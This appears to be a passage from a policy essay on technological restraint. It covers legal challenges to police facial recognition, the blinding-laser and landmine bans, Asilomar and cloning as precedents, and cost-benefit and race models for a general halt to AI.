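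A ratio of 0.70 does not make the algorithm illegal. The employer can defend it by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, an applicant can win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer while discriminating less. These rules judge the selection procedure, whatever the employer intended. Under the guidelines, using a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer can justify it. Someone used to judging tests this way could easily conclude that a particular program should not be in use.

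The federal government has since turned against the theory of disparate impact. In 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close most investigations that rested on disparate impact alone, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. In October 2026 it sent a rule withdrawing its guidance on adverse impact for final review, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Title VII has not changed, so private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact.

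The disparate-impact theory was much weaker against the police than against employers. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a written test for police recruits, the Supreme Court held that a racially unequal effect does not by itself violate the Constitution. In 2001 it ruled that private plaintiffs could not enforce the disparate-impact regulations that cover bodies receiving federal money. A San Franciscan who could prove that police software misidentified Black people more often would therefore have had trouble winning a lawsuit on that fact alone. But the city's supervisors could treat the same fact as a reason to legislate, as they did in 2019.

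### *Bridges* and the step from effects to tools

English law gave people more ways to challenge the police. From 2017 to 2019, South Wales Police tested live facial recognition at about 50 public events. Software compared faces in the crowd with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people, and deleted the image at once if it found no match. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020) estimates that the police may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was not on a watchlist but had twice been near the cameras. He sued, lost in 2019, and won his appeal on three of five grounds in August 2020.

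Bridges won partly on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had failed in this duty because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The judges did not find that it was, and Bridges did not claim that it was.

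The police answered that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it, but the judges observed that people misidentify faces too. A constable had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and reported that 98.5 percent of the false ones involved white people. These figures could not show whether the software was biased, because it had deleted the data of everyone who passed without an alert. If nearly everyone in the crowd was white, nearly all the false alerts would involve white people even if the software was badly biased. The manufacturer said it had trained the software on a balanced set of faces, but kept the details secret for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable, but held that it did not relieve the police of their own duty to check for bias.

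Bridges also won on privacy, because the police had left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. He won on the data protection assessment too, which was defective because of the same error. But the judges rejected his claim that the scanning was disproportionate. Its effect on him was negligible, as was its effect on everyone else in the crowd, and a very slight impact, they wrote, "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". Bridges had challenged two particular days of scanning, and the judges left open whether a court should add up the effects when someone challenges a general policy. Even so, the ruling is discouraging for anyone who complains that a technology does a little harm to many people.

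Tomlinson (2020) called *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition. The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully but did not ban the technology, and South Wales Police later resumed using it.

Anti-discrimination law forbids certain effects and leaves the choice of tool to the user, but it still supported bans on particular tools in two ways. It established that a program can discriminate without anyone intending it, so campaigners did not have to prove that police officers were racist. It also showed how hard it is to deal with discriminatory effects case by case. People whom facial recognition misidentifies may never find out, the police may hold no record of everyone scanned, and the manufacturer may refuse to let anyone inspect its software. A council may then reasonably prefer a simple ban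 to years of lawsuits over the tool's results. This argument for a ban rests on the difficulty of enforcement, so it weakens if independent testers can examine the software. The same law can then support keeping an accurate program, just as the rule of distinction might support an accurate weapon.

### What law a general halt could have used

The closest existing rule that supporters of a general halt could have tried to extend to AI before 2023 was the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The Rio Declaration is not a binding treaty and concerns the environment, though its reasoning seems to suit a danger that experts dispute. Because it covers only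 cost-effective measures, supporters would still have had to argue over what a halt would cost. The principle also sets no limit on how uncertain a danger can be and still justify action.

The precautionary approach has supported broad restraint. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity cited it when they agreed that no climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. Their decision was not binding and exempted small-scale research. They could agree because the convention already gave them a regular meeting and a reason to consider anything that might harm wildlife. No treaty gave states a similar meeting about AI as a whole, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could consider AI only as a weapon.

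International law also includes a duty not to cause serious harm to other states. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that damaged land in Washington State. It awarded compensation and limited the emissions, but let the smelter keep running. A better model for a halt is the case that Australia and New Zealand brought in 1973 against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The International Court of Justice ordered France, in the interim, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory. France refused to take part in the case and kept testing. The court closed the case in 1974 after France announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

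A government that feared general AI would have had a harder case than Australia's, because instruments could detect fallout, whereas nothing comparable had crossed a border from an AI laboratory. The duty also requires only reasonable care, so a state could respond by regulating its companies. The court can hear a dispute between states only if they consent, and the United States, where many of the leading companies are based, withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. The UN General Assembly could have asked the court for an advisory opinion, as it did about nuclear weapons in 1994, but a majority of states would first have had to support the request, and the opinion would not have been binding.

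Product liability lets a person sue the maker of a defective product in a national court. It could discourage careless companies, but it mainly compensates people after they have been hurt, so a claim needs a product, a defect and a victim. Most of the systems that worried the proponents of a halt did not yet exist. Lawyers were unsure whether software counted as a product, and the European Commission proposed to settle that question for the European Union only in September 2022. The threat of damages also works poorly against a catastrophe so large that the company could never pay for it, or one that left nobody to sue.

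A 2008 lawsuit shows how an American court might have treated a request to stop research because it could cause a catastrophe. Two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole or otherwise endanger the Earth. They relied on an environmental law that requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects. The court dismissed the case because the American share of the project was too small for that law to apply. In 2010 an appeals court held that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle anyone to sue. Fears about the collider had much weaker scientific support than fears about general AI, but the rule about speculative fear would have been an obstacle to a lawsuit over either.

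Scholars of the law of war came closest to discussing machines as capable as people. Schmitt and Thurnher expected future weapons to have "human-like cognitive abilities", but dismissed the idea that such weapons might take on a life of their own as "a fantastical Hollywood invention". They compared a machine that stopped obeying to a missile that loses its guidance. Humanitarian law already deals with malfunctioning weapons, so they thought the prospect called for better engineering rather than a new rule.

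Courts and treaty bodies need an existing rule or mandate before they can act, and very little law offered a basis for a general halt to AI. National legislatures, however, can forbid something that no earlier law has covered. The US Congress or the British Parliament could have debated a general halt at any time if a member had introduced a bill.

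## Precedents: the bans on blinding lasers and landmines

Opponents of autonomous weapons could answer the common objection that bans never work with two recent examples of bans that did. States agreed in 1995 to ban blinding lasers, which no army had yet put into general use, and in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines, which armies had already laid by the millions.

### How states banned blinding lasers

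The laser ban followed two decades of failed attempts. At meetings of government experts in 1974 and 1976, some delegates doubted that anyone would build such weapons soon. A few countries raised the subject again at the conference that produced the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980, but found too little support to pursue it. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution against blinding lasers at an international Red Cross conference, but the conference did not adopt it. Sweden failed twice more in 1988 with a weaker proposal that would have let armies use lasers to dazzle soldiers and find targets.

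American military lawyers took these failures as evidence that the weapons were legal. The ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* reprints an opinion that the US Army's chief lawyer, Hugh Overholt, signed in September 1988. If the law already forbade such lasers, he argued, nobody would have needed to propose a new rule. He also thought them more humane than bullets and shells, which can blind people too but often kill them. He added that a ban would have an odd result, because a laser measuring the distance to a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, but aiming the same laser at a soldier walking ten metres away would be illegal.

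The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gathered evidence against such arguments at its four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) recounts some of it. Ordinary weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and about half of all wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but a blinded soldier never does. Comparing blinding with killing was misleading, since most soldiers who are shot survive. The experts also thought it nearly impossible to build a laser weapon that would only dazzle. Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity, so they could discuss a ban without committing their governments to one.

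The United States opposed any restriction on blinding lasers until a few weeks before the ban. In the 1980s, American officials had condemned Soviet work on these weapons while their own forces were developing them. By some estimates, the country had spent more than $400 million on them by 1995 without fully fielding one. In February 1995, when at least 25 governments supported a ban, President Clinton told members of Congress that negotiating about lasers might distract from landmines. That May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes. Meanwhile, a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" the eyes.

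On 31 August the US Army ordered the first units of its most advanced portable laser weapon. It planned to buy about 2,500. The next day the Defense Department announced that it would prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently. The department cancelled the weapon on 5 October, and eight days later the CCW's members, meeting in Vienna, adopted a ban.

Peters reports that Defense Secretary William Perry had found little support for blinding among senior officers. One of his officials, Jan Lodal, said blinding made many people uncomfortable and there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The Marine Corps also feared that enemy lasers would blind its own troops as they looked through binoculars.

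The ban, which became Protocol IV to the CCW, is narrow:

- It forbids armies to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if the weapon has other combat functions too.
- It protects only unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses.
- It forbids states to transfer the weapons to anyone, but does not forbid them to make or keep them.
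- It requires armies to take all feasible precautions against blinding people with their other lasers.
- It exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment.

This last provision preserves Overholt's oddity, since blinding the soldiers on the tank can still be lawful. It also leaves a large gap, because binoculars concentrate a laser beam onto the user's eye. Negotiators added the words about optical equipment in the final week. Some of America's NATO allies had wanted to ban blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device, but the American delegates insisted on a ban on weapons designed to blind. A US Army lawyer then argued that even this ban covered only mass blinding, not the blinding of individual soldiers. Perry rejected his reading in May 1996.

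### Landmines and the Ottawa process

The delegates who agreed on lasers in Vienna could not agree on landmines. After two more meetings in Geneva, they adopted stricter rules in May 1996 on where armies could lay mines and how long the mines could stay active, but they did not ban them. Under the consensus rule, any government that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban.

In October 1996 Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa. At its close the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. In the talks that followed, a two-thirds majority could settle a dispute, and only states that had declared their support for a ban had full voting rights. Other governments could attend as observers, as the campaigners did. China, India and Russia stayed out. The United States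 joined the final negotiations and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, but left when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

The Ottawa treaty on landmines is much stricter than the laser protocol. It forbids states to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines and requires them to destroy their stocks and clear mined land. But many of the countries with the largest armies never joined, including China, Russia and the United States. All three accepted the CCW's weaker ban on lasers, the United States later than the others.

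### From lasers to autonomous weapons

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch urged the CCW's delegates to treat the laser protocol as a model. The argument in Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* has five steps:

1. States banned blinding lasers before armies had used them in earnest, so they can ban a weapon in advance.
2. Five considerations helped to persuade them. Blinding lasers offended the public conscience, threatened civilians, would spread to terrorists and repressive governments, and were of uncertain legality, and a ban could spare legitimate uses of lasers.
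3. The same considerations apply to fully autonomous weapons.
4. Autonomous weapons also differ from lasers, chiefly because they are a broad class of weapons and might revolutionise warfare, but this makes a ban more urgent.
5. States should therefore ban them in advance with a new protocol.

The closest parallel between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons is the fear that they would spread. The ICRC told delegates in 1995 that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and its experts had predicted that rich countries would lose their lead within 20 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch thinks this helped convince armies that they would be safer if nobody had the weapons. In July 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers gave a similar warning about autonomous weapons, which they expected to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

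The parallel between autonomous weapons and blinding lasers is weaker in two respects. Danger to civilians was the main objection to autonomous weapons but only a supporting argument against lasers, which states banned mostly for what they would do to soldiers. Autonomous weapons were also harder to separate from legitimate technology. Diplomats could protect rangefinders by forbidding only lasers designed to blind. Human Rights Watch proposed forbidding research only if it could be used solely for autonomous weapons or if the researchers openly intended it for them. Much of the relevant software could also steer a car or a remotely controlled drone, so this rule would have interfered very little with AI research but would have been easy to evade.

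The argument's biggest error is in its fourth step. If a weapon might revolutionise warfare, there is more reason to ban it, but armies also have more reason to want it. Human Rights Watch considered how the difference affects the need for a ban, but not how it affects whether governments would agree to one.

Rebecca Crootof, an American scholar of technology law, made this objection within weeks in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She merged eight traits that she had found in successful weapons bans with seven factors from a similar study by Sean Watts, producing a list of twelve. The right-hand column of this table gives her view of autonomous weapons.

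| A ban is more likely to succeed if... | Autonomous weapons, according to Crootof |
|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | They are uniquely effective where people would die or react too slowly |
| Armies can reach a similar goal by other means | Often they cannot |
| The weapon resembles others and people understand its effects | No other weapon can act so independently |
| States have regulated it or something similar before | They have not |
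| It is unlikely to disrupt society or military affairs | It might disrupt them a great deal |
| Armed forces have not yet adopted it | Some already use such weapons |
| It causes superfluous injury | It need not |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | Armies can use it in a discriminate way |
| It is notorious enough to rouse the public and campaigners | It is |
| States are committed to regulating it | Most states that develop such weapons are uninterested or opposed |
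| The ban is clear and narrow | Nobody agrees on what it would cover |
| Others can identify violations | This would be extremely difficult |

Crootof thought that only the engagement of campaigners and the public favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. She thought the other traits were irrelevant or inconclusive, or suggested that the weapons would resist regulation. Blinding lasers had many of the traits that favour a ban. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and they could keep lasers that dazzle and even lasers that kill, a result she calls "morally bizarre". She thought autonomous weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which people had tried and failed to ban.

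Landmines are a useful test of Crootof's list because they only partly fit it. In 1995 most armies had mines, many officers thought them indispensable, and several major powers opposed a ban. But mines were also notorious, indiscriminate and easy to define. Most governments gave them up, so a ban can succeed without all twelve traits. Crootof does not weight the traits, so we cannot tell from her list whether a very strong campaign might make up for several missing ones. Her finding is a good reason to doubt that the laser ban would be repeated, but the count of one in twelve is less precise than it looks.

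Rosert and Sauer reached a similar conclusion when they compared the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons. All three campaigns had the support of gatekeepers, established organisations whose adoption of an issue leads others to take it seriously. The main gatekeepers for weapons were Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. Sweden and France had led the effort against lasers, and Canada had led the effort against landmines, but no influential government had taken up a ban on autonomous weapons. By the spring of 2020 thirty states supported one, most of them in the global South. Rosert and Sauer thought this was too few for the campaign to succeed, and too few to justify leaving the CCW as the opponents of landmines had done.

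They also thought that campaigners were copying the earlier bans too closely, because lasers and mines are kinds of object, whereas autonomy is a function that comes in degrees. They recommended requiring meaningful human control over weapons instead of banning a category of weapon. They also suggested that the CCW could vote by majority, because consensus is a tradition that the convention does not strictly require. Their comparison identifies differences between the campaigns, but three cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

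### What the precedents did

A single successful ban is enough to show that bans of its kind are possible, but it helps predict that a particular new ban will work only if the new case resembles the old one in whatever made the old one succeed. Human Rights Watch had strong evidence that states could ban a weapon in advance, and it tried to use the same evidence to predict that a new ban would work.

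Later events suggest that governments accepted only the first point. Human Rights Watch had asked them to set up a formal group on autonomous weapons for 2016, agree that December to negotiate a protocol, and finish it within one or two years. Governments created the group only in December 2016 and never gave it a mandate to negotiate a ban. Even Crootof, who rejected the comparison with lasers, supported the formal group. A government could agree that the subject deserved discussion without believing that autonomous weapons would be banned as blinding lasers had been.

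It is harder to say how much the precedents helped get autonomous weapons onto the agenda. States had agreed to discuss them in 2013, two years before Human Rights Watch wrote its memorandum. The CCW had already banned one weapon in advance, so delegates could not easily argue that advance bans were outside the convention's purpose. But the campaigners' experience and contacts might have been enough on their own.

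The laser ban is also weaker evidence of what a ban can achieve than its supporters suggest. Crootof calls it by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon, since no state has used such lasers in armed conflict. But the ban deserves credit for that only if armies would otherwise have used them. The Pentagon could find no military need for blinding lasers when it gave them up, so even without a ban, many armies might not have used them. The landmine treaty is a more demanding test because it took a common weapon away from armies that valued it.

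### The precedents in 2026

Five European countries have left the landmine treaty, the first states to do so since it took effect in 1999. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each withdrawal was due to take effect six months later. All five, which fear Russia, cited regional security. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028.

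Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state that withdraws during an armed conflict remains bound by the treaty. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of its war with Russia, which never joined the treaty and uses mines extensively. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since made and used mines, including some that drones can drop.

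The Mine Ban Treaty still binds 162 countries, and its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, during a conflict, and Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) presents this as an example for others. But Lebanon says it has never produced or exported mines, and its own land is heavily mined, so it had more to gain from the treaty than Finland, which withdrew. Withdrawals like Finland's suggest that a ban on a useful weapon is at risk whenever its members start to feel threatened. No comparable group of states has left the protocol on blinding lasers, perhaps because hardly any want to use them.

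Some scholars of international law have recently argued that a ban made in advance can be valuable even if it fails at first, because later negotiators can build on it. In 1868 nineteen states agreed not to use exploding bullets against one another. Britain later developed the dum-dum bullet, which expands in the body without exploding and so escaped the ban. Other governments argued that it caused the same sort of wound and prohibited it at the Hague conference of 1899. By 1907 Britain had accepted the prohibition too.

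The same conference banned dropping bombs from balloons, but only for five years. By the time the ban was due for renewal, aircraft looked much more useful, and several major powers refused to renew it. Lawyers drafted new rules on bombing in 1923, but no state ratified them. States agreed on detailed treaty rules only in 1977, long after the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The history of bullets supports the scholars' argument well, but the history of bombing supports it only if rules agreed nearly eighty years later count as progress. The argument is also hard to test, since almost any failed ban might still prove useful later. If the argument is right, the stalled talks on autonomous weapons might still contribute to a treaty.

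### Precedents for a general halt

The bans on blinding lasers and landmines were weak precedents for a general halt to AI because neither stopped a field of research, and biology offered closer ones.

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. Nobody had fallen ill, but the scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume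 under precautions that matched the estimated risk. This agreement largely ended the pause, which people often call the Asilomar moratorium.

Politicians became involved the following year. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. It later extended the moratorium, then let the work proceed under local safety rules in early 1977. A city council had halted research over a speculative danger more than forty years before San Francisco restricted facial recognition.

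The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments is in one respect a very good precedent for halting AI, since researchers stopped their own work to prevent a harm that had never happened. But they stopped only two kinds of experiment, for about seven months, and they had a good idea of how they could resume, by working in sealed laboratories and using weakened bacteria that would die outside. Many of them also depended on public grants, so the US National Institutes of Health could enforce the safety guidelines it issued in 1976 by withholding money. By the 2010s private companies were doing much of the leading AI research, and no funding agency could enforce rules on them in that way.

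Human cloning is another partial precedent. Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and in January 1998 nineteen European states signed an agreement to prohibit human cloning. At the United Nations, almost every government opposed cloning a baby, but they could not agree on whether to ban cloning embryos for medical research too. France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies alone, while the United States and others wanted it to cover the research as well. The two sides never agreed on a treaty, and in 2005 the General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration that 34 states voted against.

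In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, reported roughly 160 candidate cases of technological restraint. That many cases are a good answer to the claim that people always build whatever they can, though each would need checking, because people also abandon technologies that cost too much or do not work. A case in which a country gave up one weapon or one medical procedure is also a precedent for a narrow restraint, and is little evidence about whether anyone could halt a general-purpose technology (one used across most of the economy).

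Before 2023 people seldom cited these precedents as grounds for halting AI. One reason may be that technologies nobody built are easy to overlook, and Maas's list appeared only in 2022. But AI researchers knew about Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference there, where researchers drew up 23 principles for the safe development of AI. Under these principles, developers should plan for catastrophic risks and avoid racing each other at the expense of safety. The researchers followed the 1975 example of scientists writing their own safety rules, but they did not call for a moratorium like the one that had preceded those rules.

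Once people began to argue for slowing AI down, they quickly found precedents. In December 2022 Grace listed recombinant DNA and human cloning among the technologies that people had held back out of caution. Three months later the Future of Life Institute cited human cloning in its letter asking for a pause. Both precedents were decades old, so a lack of precedents cannot be the main reason that hardly anyone had asked for a halt before.

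## What restraint would have cost, and whom

Under the ban on blinding lasers, American forces lost whatever use they would still have had for the lasers, though other weapons could do much of the same work. The money that the United States had already spent on developing the lasers was gone with or without a ban, so it was not a loss from the ban. More generally, people who hold back from using a technology lose the value it would have had for them, less what they can recover through substitutes.

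Cost may not explain much about why a general halt to AI was politically unthinkable, because governments often discuss expensive proposals. This holds even if, as is usually argued, narrow restraints were cheap and a general halt would have been extremely expensive.

### Military value and horror

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared attempts to limit weapons, ranging from ancient rules against poison to the landmine treaty. In their model, states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived "horribleness", which includes the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians and the risk that it will destabilise a crisis. Military value usually matters most, because states put their own security first. To work, a ban that states want also needs a clear rule, some way to detect cheating and, ideally, only a few countries whose agreement is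 essential.

States can agree to ban a useful weapon if it is not decisive. Poison gas has some military value because it forces enemy soldiers into masks, in which they see, breathe and shoot badly. Most states have given it up anyway, since they think this advantage is smaller than the suffering it causes and fear that an enemy would reply in kind. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas by almost any standard, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else is as effective.

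Blinding lasers were easy to ban because armies could still use lasers to dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think this alternative helps explain why the ban succeeded. The Red Cross's experts had doubted that dazzling would work as intended, but armies could also still use rifles.

The model's weakness is that nobody can measure horror independently of how states behave. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is unclear why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war. A ban's success can therefore be mistaken for proof that the weapon was horrible enough. Military value is easier to judge in advance, at least for weapons that armies have tried. Armies do not yet depend on a new technology, which makes it easier to give up, but they also do not know how much military value they would lose.

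A ban on all military AI would require states to give up far more than a ban on a particular use. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to the states of the late nineteenth century agreeing on "no industrialization". Those states did try to limit submarines, aircraft and gas, but they kept their factories and railways. A general halt would also cover civilian AI but would stop only further development, so a closer parallel would be an agreement in 1890 to keep existing factories and never improve them. States would still have given up a great deal, and nobody at the time could have said how much.

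### The decision as an inequality

A government that weighed only costs and benefits would favour restraint when:

q × p × H > V − S

H is the harm, p is the probability that restraint would prevent it if everyone complied, and q is the probability that rivals comply. V is the value forgone, and S is how much of that value substitutes would recover. The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units.

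| | Blinding lasers | General halt to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (H) | 40 | 10,000,000 |
| Chance that restraint would prevent it (p) | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that rivals comply (q) | 80% | 20% |
| **Expected harm avoided** | **16** | **20,000** |
| Value forgone (V) | 10 | 10,000 |
| What substitutes recover (S) | 8 | 1,000 |
| **Cost of restraint** | **2** | **9,000** |

The laser ban passes easily. The general halt also passes because the catastrophe is so large, although the halt costs 4,500 times as much, will probably fail because rivals cheat, and would have only a 1 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe even if they complied.

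The inequality leaves out the extra loss to a country that stops while its rivals carry on. Suppose this loss is 10,000. With an 80 percent chance that rivals cheat, it adds 8,000 to the expected cost, bringing it to 17,000, and the halt still passes. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that p is 1 percent. Even without the extra loss, the halt passes only if p is above 0.45 percent. If p is 0.1 percent, the expected harm avoided is 2,000 and the halt fails badly. Many people would also distrust, with some reason, any argument that multiplies a guessed probability by an enormous number.

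Still, a legislator did not have to accept the 1 percent figure to ask for a hearing. Hearings take little effort and are held partly to find out whether such numbers are plausible. The prospect of large losses could explain why a legislature would vote against a general halt, but it does not by itself explain why no legislature had one to vote on.

### Who pays and who gains

Governments seldom just add up a policy's costs and benefits, because these fall on different people. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small group or are spread over many people. A small group with a lot at stake will organise, while millions of people who each have a little at stake mostly will not.

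| | Benefits to a few | Benefits to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as employers and unions do over labour law. | Entrepreneurial politics: the losers are organised and the winners are not, as with pollution controls on factories. |
| **Costs to many** | Client politics: a small group gains and hardly anyone notices the cost, as with farm subsidies. | Majoritarian politics: nearly everyone pays and nearly everyone gains, as with state pensions. |

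A ban on police facial recognition mostly belongs to entrepreneurial politics, in which the benefits are spread widely and the costs fall on a few. Anyone who walks down a street benefits a little, while the police lose a tool and a few companies lose a customer. A general halt would have been a much harder case of the same kind. Its benefit would have gone to everyone alive and to people not yet born, who cannot lobby. Much of its cost would have fallen on a few very rich companies and their investors, though people who would have used better AI would also have lost something.

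Such policies do pass. Wilson cited the American car safety and air pollution laws of the 1960s and 1970s, which manufacturers opposed. He thought they passed because a skilled advocate, such as Ralph Nader on cars, mobilised the public and embarrassed the industry. His typology therefore suggests that a general halt would have needed an advocate like Nader. If hardly anyone called for a halt, the typology fits the rival explanation about as well as the usual one.

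### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a more elaborate version of the calculation for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. It responds to the objection that a moratorium is unrealistic because each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

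In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing brings none. A safe victory is worth 1. A state that loses safely gets less, and it gets nothing if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both states an amount C, which can be greater than 1. The outcome also depends on how far ahead the leading state is and how uncertain both are about what it takes to build superintelligence. Four situations can result:

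- **Safe harmony:** both states fear catastrophe so much that each prefers to pause.
- **Trust:** both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will pause only if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leader prefers to pause, but the state behind sees a chance to overtake it and races.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.

A simple calculation, again with invented chances of winning, shows how the thresholds arise. Suppose that two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and one state has paused. If the other pauses too, it has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If it races instead, its chance of winning rises to 90 percent, but 15 percent of those victories end in catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe victory is. That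 is less than 0.5 once C is above about 2. If racing raises the chance of winning only to 70 percent, the threshold falls to about 0.9. If the chance is 90 percent but the loser still gets 0.3 when there is no catastrophe, the threshold is about 1.1. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a pause is easier to sustain when states are less sure of winning a race or have less to gain from it.

Most people would think human extinction more than twice as bad as losing a technological contest. The important question is therefore whether leaders believe the risk is anywhere near 15 percent. The support for that figure is weak. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so about half or more put the chance lower. The paper also cites open letters and opinion polls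 as evidence that the perceived danger is growing. In one poll, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, but poll respondents do not decide whether their countries race.

The model also understates the losses from pausing. It assumes that a state that pauses can still win later, in safety, and none of its main variables measures what people lose while they wait for better medicine or higher incomes. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. But it shows that a pause can be in a state's own interest even if the state cares nothing for the rest of the world.

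### Facial recognition: cheap bans and their repeal

San Francisco gave up very little when its supervisors voted eight to one for a ban on facial recognition in May 2019, because its police had barely begun to use it. The police had said they stopped testing the technology in 2017, but Wired later reported that they had signed a contract that year for software that could search mugshots, and that they shut down its servers after the ban. In Boston, which passed a ban in June 2020, the police commissioner had already said he did not want the technology until it was more accurate.

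San Francisco's ban is a small example of how prohibiting one use can also affect a general-purpose device, apparently without anyone intending it. City employees carried iPhones that could unlock by recognising their owner's face, and the ordinance made it illegal for the city to have them. In December 2019 the supervisors narrowed the ban to allow such devices if the city needed their other features and had no good alternative, but workers still could not use the facial recognition.

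The companies that withdrew from police facial recognition in June 2020 gave up even less. IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. A person who spoke to CNBC said the business brought in no significant revenue, and IBM's total revenue the year before was $77 billion. Amazon paused police use for a year and later extended the pause indefinitely. One affected customer, the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, paid Amazon about $7 a month for its searches, The Washington Post reported in 2019. Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to American police departments and promised not to start until Congress passed a law.

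A specialist company would have had to give up most of its business to make the same promise. Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs it has collected from the internet, said in 2020 that more than 2,400 American police agencies used its software, and it kept selling to them. The companies that voluntarily refused to sell facial recognition to police in 2020 were therefore those for which police work was a tiny sideline, and police departments could still buy it elsewhere.

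Some of the restraints did not last. New Orleans banned police facial recognition in December 2020. As murders rose, the mayor and the police asked to use it again, and in July 2022 the council voted four to two to allow it for investigating violent crimes. From July 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's permission to use facial recognition, but a year later a new law let them use software that had scored at least 98 percent in a federal accuracy test. California let its moratorium on facial recognition in body cameras expire at the start of 2023.

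The main change in New Orleans was in what people thought they were losing because of the ban. Politico later examined about a year of police searches under the new rule and found only about fifteen, most of which produced no match. If that year was typical, few crimes had gone unsolved because of the ban. But councillors facing a rise in murders had no such figures, and they could easily imagine a case that the software might have solved.

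Detroit's police used facial recognition regularly, but the city council still debated whether to keep paying for the software. In September 2020, three months after Robert Williams's wrongful arrest became public, it voted six to three to extend the contract for about $220,000. San Francisco's council also considered the question and decided against the technology, which its police did not rely on.

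### Autonomous weapons: an expensive ban
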